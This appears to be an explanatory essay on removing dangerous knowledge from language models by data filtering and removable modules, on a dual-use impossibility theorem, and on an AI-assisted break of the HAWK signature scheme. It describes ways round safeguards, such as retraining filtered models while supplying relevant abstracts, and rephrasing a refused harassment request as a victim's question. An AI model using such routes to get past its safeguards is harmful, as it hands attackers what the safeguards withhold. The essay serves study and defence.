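In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They had another model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on risky biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and were kept. In the strictest version of the filter, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put back the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

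The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they made stricter versions of the test. In one, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

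The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about risky biology, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. They admit that a determined attacker could train the models for much longer, but they think good training material about real weapons would be expensive to assemble.

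The models could still use the knowledge if someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. So the filter removed facts from the models but not the ability to read about biology and draw conclusions.

This means the filter removes less useful ability but also gives less protection. A vaccine laboratory could get back much of what it needs by giving a filtered model access to a private library of virology, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could open such libraries only to trusted users. But an attacker who has the right papers can put them in the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal signals when it processes risky biology, stopped the models from using the abstracts, though it would presumably hinder the vaccine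 laboratory too. None of the safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts.

### More precise removal

A filter that discards whole documents also discards harmless text. An article about growing lettuce indoors may mention pathogens once, and the word "virus" may refer to a computer program. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving the rest of biology.

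The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead of individual tokens had a smaller effect, equivalent to reducing the computation by a factor of only about 30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of its answers to a user described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Its performance didn't noticeably drop in the humanities or in sciences outside biology and medicine, but it got slightly worse at biology.

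Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar pattern in Anthropic's experiments with filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Their chosen filter caused no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities, but when they made filters too aggressive, the main losses were in ordinary chemistry and biology. This is a problem for medicine, because the subjects most closely related to a pathogen are also the ones a vaccine researcher needs most.

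The evidence of reduced danger in that study is modest. The filter lowered accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, when random guessing would score 25%. This removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but that advantage was already small.

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but stores it in a part that developers can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of its parameters for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters could change. After training, the researchers set those parameters to zero, and the model lost much of its ability to predict biology articles.

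Labels are never perfect, but this method handles mistakes better than filtering does, because once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject also tends to change them more than the others. But the model needed about 5% more computation to reach the same level on general knowledge, and it got worse at related subjects such as medicine and chemistry.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The model had a separate module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Developers can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ versions. A biosecurity laboratory could use a version with virology, while the public used one without it.

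Switching a module off worked about as well as never training on its subject, and the general part of the model performed almost as well as an ordinary model. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, the modules worked much better than filtering. After filtering, the model still predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% when the modules were switched off.

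Much of the skill in predicting a virology paper is knowledge of English and of how scientists write, which the model learns from the rest of its training data. This helps explain why the figure is as high as 60% for a subject the model is supposed to have lost. The researchers found that the gap between models with and without a subject widened as the models grew, probably because larger models get more of their advantage from specialised facts.

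### What the tests measured

These experiments used models far smaller than the ones that now prove open conjectures.

| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Main measure of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Risky biology | Multiple-choice questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Not disclosed | Weapons information | Multiple-choice questions |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Text prediction, exams and short answers |
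| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Text prediction |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | Text prediction |

None of the tests included a problem that people had failed to solve, and models of this size would probably have failed at one with or without the missing subject. "No loss of general ability" therefore means no loss on questions with known answers.

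An average test score, like perplexity, can barely change even when a model loses important knowledge. If the removed knowledge is essential for five of a test's 10,000 questions, the score drops by at most 0.05 percentage points. But one of those five questions might concern how a virus enters nerve cells, and a new treatment for a brain disease might depend on the answer. The class-group proof by Google's Cogentic used a tool that is rare in that area of number theory. A developer choosing what to delete can't know which facts will turn out to be useful in similarly unexpected ways.

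The tests may also overstate how much of the danger is gone. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a forbidden skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few in the prompt. They add that their classifier removes text related to medical knowledge, which isn't quite the same as the text that makes a model good at medicine. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted a summary of their work on LessWrong, the discussion turned to whether removal would still help once models could work out the missing knowledge themselves. One reply was that it would, because a model that first has to read millions of tokens of virology costs more to misuse, and the company running it can monitor what people give it to read.

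Outsiders can't easily answer this question by studying the leading models. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could certainly filter their data this way but are "incredibly secretive" about their training. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for a model whose parameters it released publicly. When Anthropic described the research on removable modules, it hadn't used them in any of its products and wasn't sure it ever would.

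Removal probably works best on knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why filtering works for scientific facts but not reliably for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Skills learned from throughout the data, such as reasoning carefully or finding the weak point in an argument, should be just as hard to filter out. Roland and colleagues accept that a dangerous ability may be impossible to separate from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

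### Advice that helps both sides

Some useful and dangerous abilities overlap because the same information serves both, however a model stores it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) start *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* with a small example. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, and it refused. They then said they suspected a coworker of planning this against them and asked what to watch for. Claude listed likely tactics, with sample phrases. Anyone who wanted to torment a coworker could get the list by asking the second question.

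A cleverer answer might help the victim without helping the bully. Mattsson and colleagues study whether such answers always exist, using a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI that can solve the game gives advice that both players can read.

Suppose a guard can protect either a bank or a museum each night, and a thief can rob either. The table gives the loss in millions.

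| | Thief goes to the bank | Thief goes to the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at the bank | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at the museum | 3 | 0 |

If the guard is at the bank with probability $p$, the average loss in millions is $3(1-p)$ when the thief goes to the bank and $p$ when the thief goes to the museum. The guard does best by making these equal, which gives $p = 3/4$ and an average loss of 0.75 million whatever the thief does. The thief does best by going to the bank with probability $q = 1/4$, the solution to $1 - q = 3q$.

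In a game with hundreds of options, the hard part is finding which of them belong in each player's best plan. The defender's best plan shows which options the defender should use, and the attacker's useful options are the ones that do the most damage against that plan. The attacker then only has to solve a set of linear equations like the one for $q$. Mattsson and colleagues prove that this works in almost all games of this type.

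They conclude that three conditions cannot all hold:

1. The advice always lets the defender work out their best plan.
2. In at least one game, the advice does not let the attacker work out theirs.
3. Both players get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

If the advice gives the defender the best defence, the attacker can read the same advice. The theorem assumes that the attacker can calculate anything the defender can and can also solve linear equations, so the attacker can derive the best attack from the best defence. This would happen in every game, which contradicts the second condition.

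Any two of the conditions can hold at the same time if the attacker couldn't find the best attack without help. The AI can advise the defender in private, advise everyone in public, or say nothing.

"Couldn't find" has a technical meaning here. An ordinary computer can solve these games in a reasonable time, but computer scientists believe that dividing the work among many processors speeds it up much less than it does for linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues also give an example based on the more familiar gap between P and NP. A defender has shields of different strengths to divide between two gates. With strengths of 3, 5 and 8, an equal division is possible, because 3 + 5 = 8. If there is an equal division, the attacker should choose the left gate two-thirds of the time, and otherwise half the time. Nobody knows a quick method that always finds an equal division for a long list of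 shields, but the defender's best plan uses one whenever one exists. An attacker who sees the plan therefore learns which odds to use.

The second condition concerns what the attacker can work out, not how much damage the attacker does. Suppose that before getting any advice, the guard spends half the nights at each place, and the thief notices and always robs the bank, for an average loss of 1.5 million. Public advice lets both find their best plans, and the average loss falls to 0.75 million. By the theorem's standard, the advice is as harmful as possible, yet the guard is better off. So the theorem doesn't show that public advice always does more harm than good.

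### Sharing information with one side or both

A second group of results is about facts that the AI knows and the players don't. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one of them. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise, each counts as getting half.

With no advice, each player gets half on average, because neither has an advantage. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender always goes to the right place. The attacker guesses right half the time, and then they share the treasure. When the attacker guesses wrong, the defender gets all of it, so the defender's average is

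$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

If the AI tells both players, both go to the right place and the defender is back to half, so public information doesn't help the defender in this game.

Sometimes the AI can avoid the conflict by sharing only part of what it knows. Suppose there are four equally likely situations. In two of them, the result depends only on which of two patches the defender installs. In the other two, it depends only on which of two doors the attacker tries. If the AI announces everything, the defender wins in the first two situations and the attacker wins in the others, so the defender wins half the time. If the AI names the right patch when there is one but doesn't reveal which door is open, the attacker learns nothing useful. The defender then wins every time in the first two situations and half the time in the others, or three-quarters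 of the time overall, which is as often as with private information about the treasure.

To separate useful ability from dangerous ability, a developer has to know which facts help which side. For example, it is probably safe to publish how to store vaccine doses, but it may not be safe to publish how a virus escapes immunity. In larger problems, even an exact description of the game between the sides may not be enough to decide what to publish, because the best public announcement can be very hard to calculate.

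An AI can also reveal information by staying silent. Mattsson and colleagues describe a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without any AI, the attacker doesn't know which and makes a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a score of 2. If an AI that wants to help can prove to everyone that a strong defender is strong, the attacker leaves strong defenders alone, and they score 3. But the attacker infers that any defender the AI says nothing about is weak and makes a major attack, which leaves that defender with −10. The average score falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the AI shared information only when doing so helped. The AI could have prevented this by firmly committing to say nothing about any defender.

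### Where the theorem applies

The theorem applies only if the AI cannot tell who is asking. If a company checks its users, it can give the laboratory an answer that it withholds from everyone else, and the third condition no longer holds. Removable modules are one way to do this. Mattsson and colleagues also mention asking follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an impostor, and encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it. Each method can fail, since an attacker might steal a laboratory's password or behave well for months to gain trust. With these methods, the defence depends on checking people, which is a different task from finding harmless answers.

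The first condition is also demanding, because it requires complete help in every game. An AI that gives slightly vague advice might help the defender nearly as much as a precise one, yet leave the attacker with a lot of work. The theorem doesn't quantify how much help a defender must give up to deny an attacker a given amount. Mattsson and colleagues point out that market pressure would work against such vagueness, since customers want the best answer they can get.

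Many of the problems people want solved don't involve an opponent who reads the advice. A tumour doesn't change because doctors have learned how to treat it. Knowledge of tumours might still help a poisoner, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that, and researchers would have to study the biology to find out. A single-field system that designs batteries may likewise be of little use to an attacker.

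The theorem also doesn't cover limits on what an AI may do by itself, since it already describes an AI that may only give advice. A ceiling on overall ability could reduce the help available to both sides, but we can't tell from the theorem which would lose more. The theorem does give a reason to doubt that developers can always solve the dual-use problem by finding a better answer, especially in computer security, where both sides often need the same fact.

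### The weakness in HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer confirm that a message or software update came from its supposed sender. Engineers fear that future quantum computers will be able to forge most of today's signatures, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new schemes in 2022. One candidate was HAWK, which researchers at Leiden University helped design. The university reported in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that AI had helped find a weakness in HAWK.

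HAWK survived two years of expert review. Then Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a much faster way to attack it. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly managed the project while several copies of the model did the mathematics.

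HAWK's security relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A grid of squares looks the same after a quarter-turn, and HAWK's lattice turned out to have a less obvious symmetry that an attacker could exploit. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but nobody had found a usable one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the symmetry cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. A server with 96 processor cores could recover the key in less than four hours, according to The Hacker News (2026).

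The larger versions remained impractical to attack. But the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

The helpful and harmful abilities here were the same. To warn HAWK's designers, the model had to find a way to break HAWK, and a forger would have wanted the same method. The model relied on general skill in mathematics, published research and the ability to run calculations, so there was no separate store of dangerous facts to remove. If Anthropic had removed the model's ability to work with lattices, nobody could have used it to break HAWK or to learn that HAWK was weak, and the flaw would have remained for someone else to find.

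The discovery was useful because it came before anyone had deployed HAWK, so a forger who learned of the flaw had nothing to attack. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the method on 28 July, when it also informed NIST's public mailing list. The defenders therefore had the information weeks before the public did, as in the version of the treasure game where only the defender hears. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com. NIST publishes its candidates so that people can find such flaws before anyone relies on them.

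The same model also improved an attack on AES, a cipher that protects a lot of internet traffic. The attack works only on a weakened version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and is still far too slow to use, so publishing it put nobody at risk. Anthropic leaves open what researchers should do when a model finds a practical flaw in a system in use.

Publishing such a flaw at once would let attackers start that day, while replacing a cipher in millions of devices could take years. A private warning would give defenders a head start, but only until someone else found the flaw. If it were no harder to find than the one in HAWK, a rival with a similar model could find it in 60 hours for $100,000.
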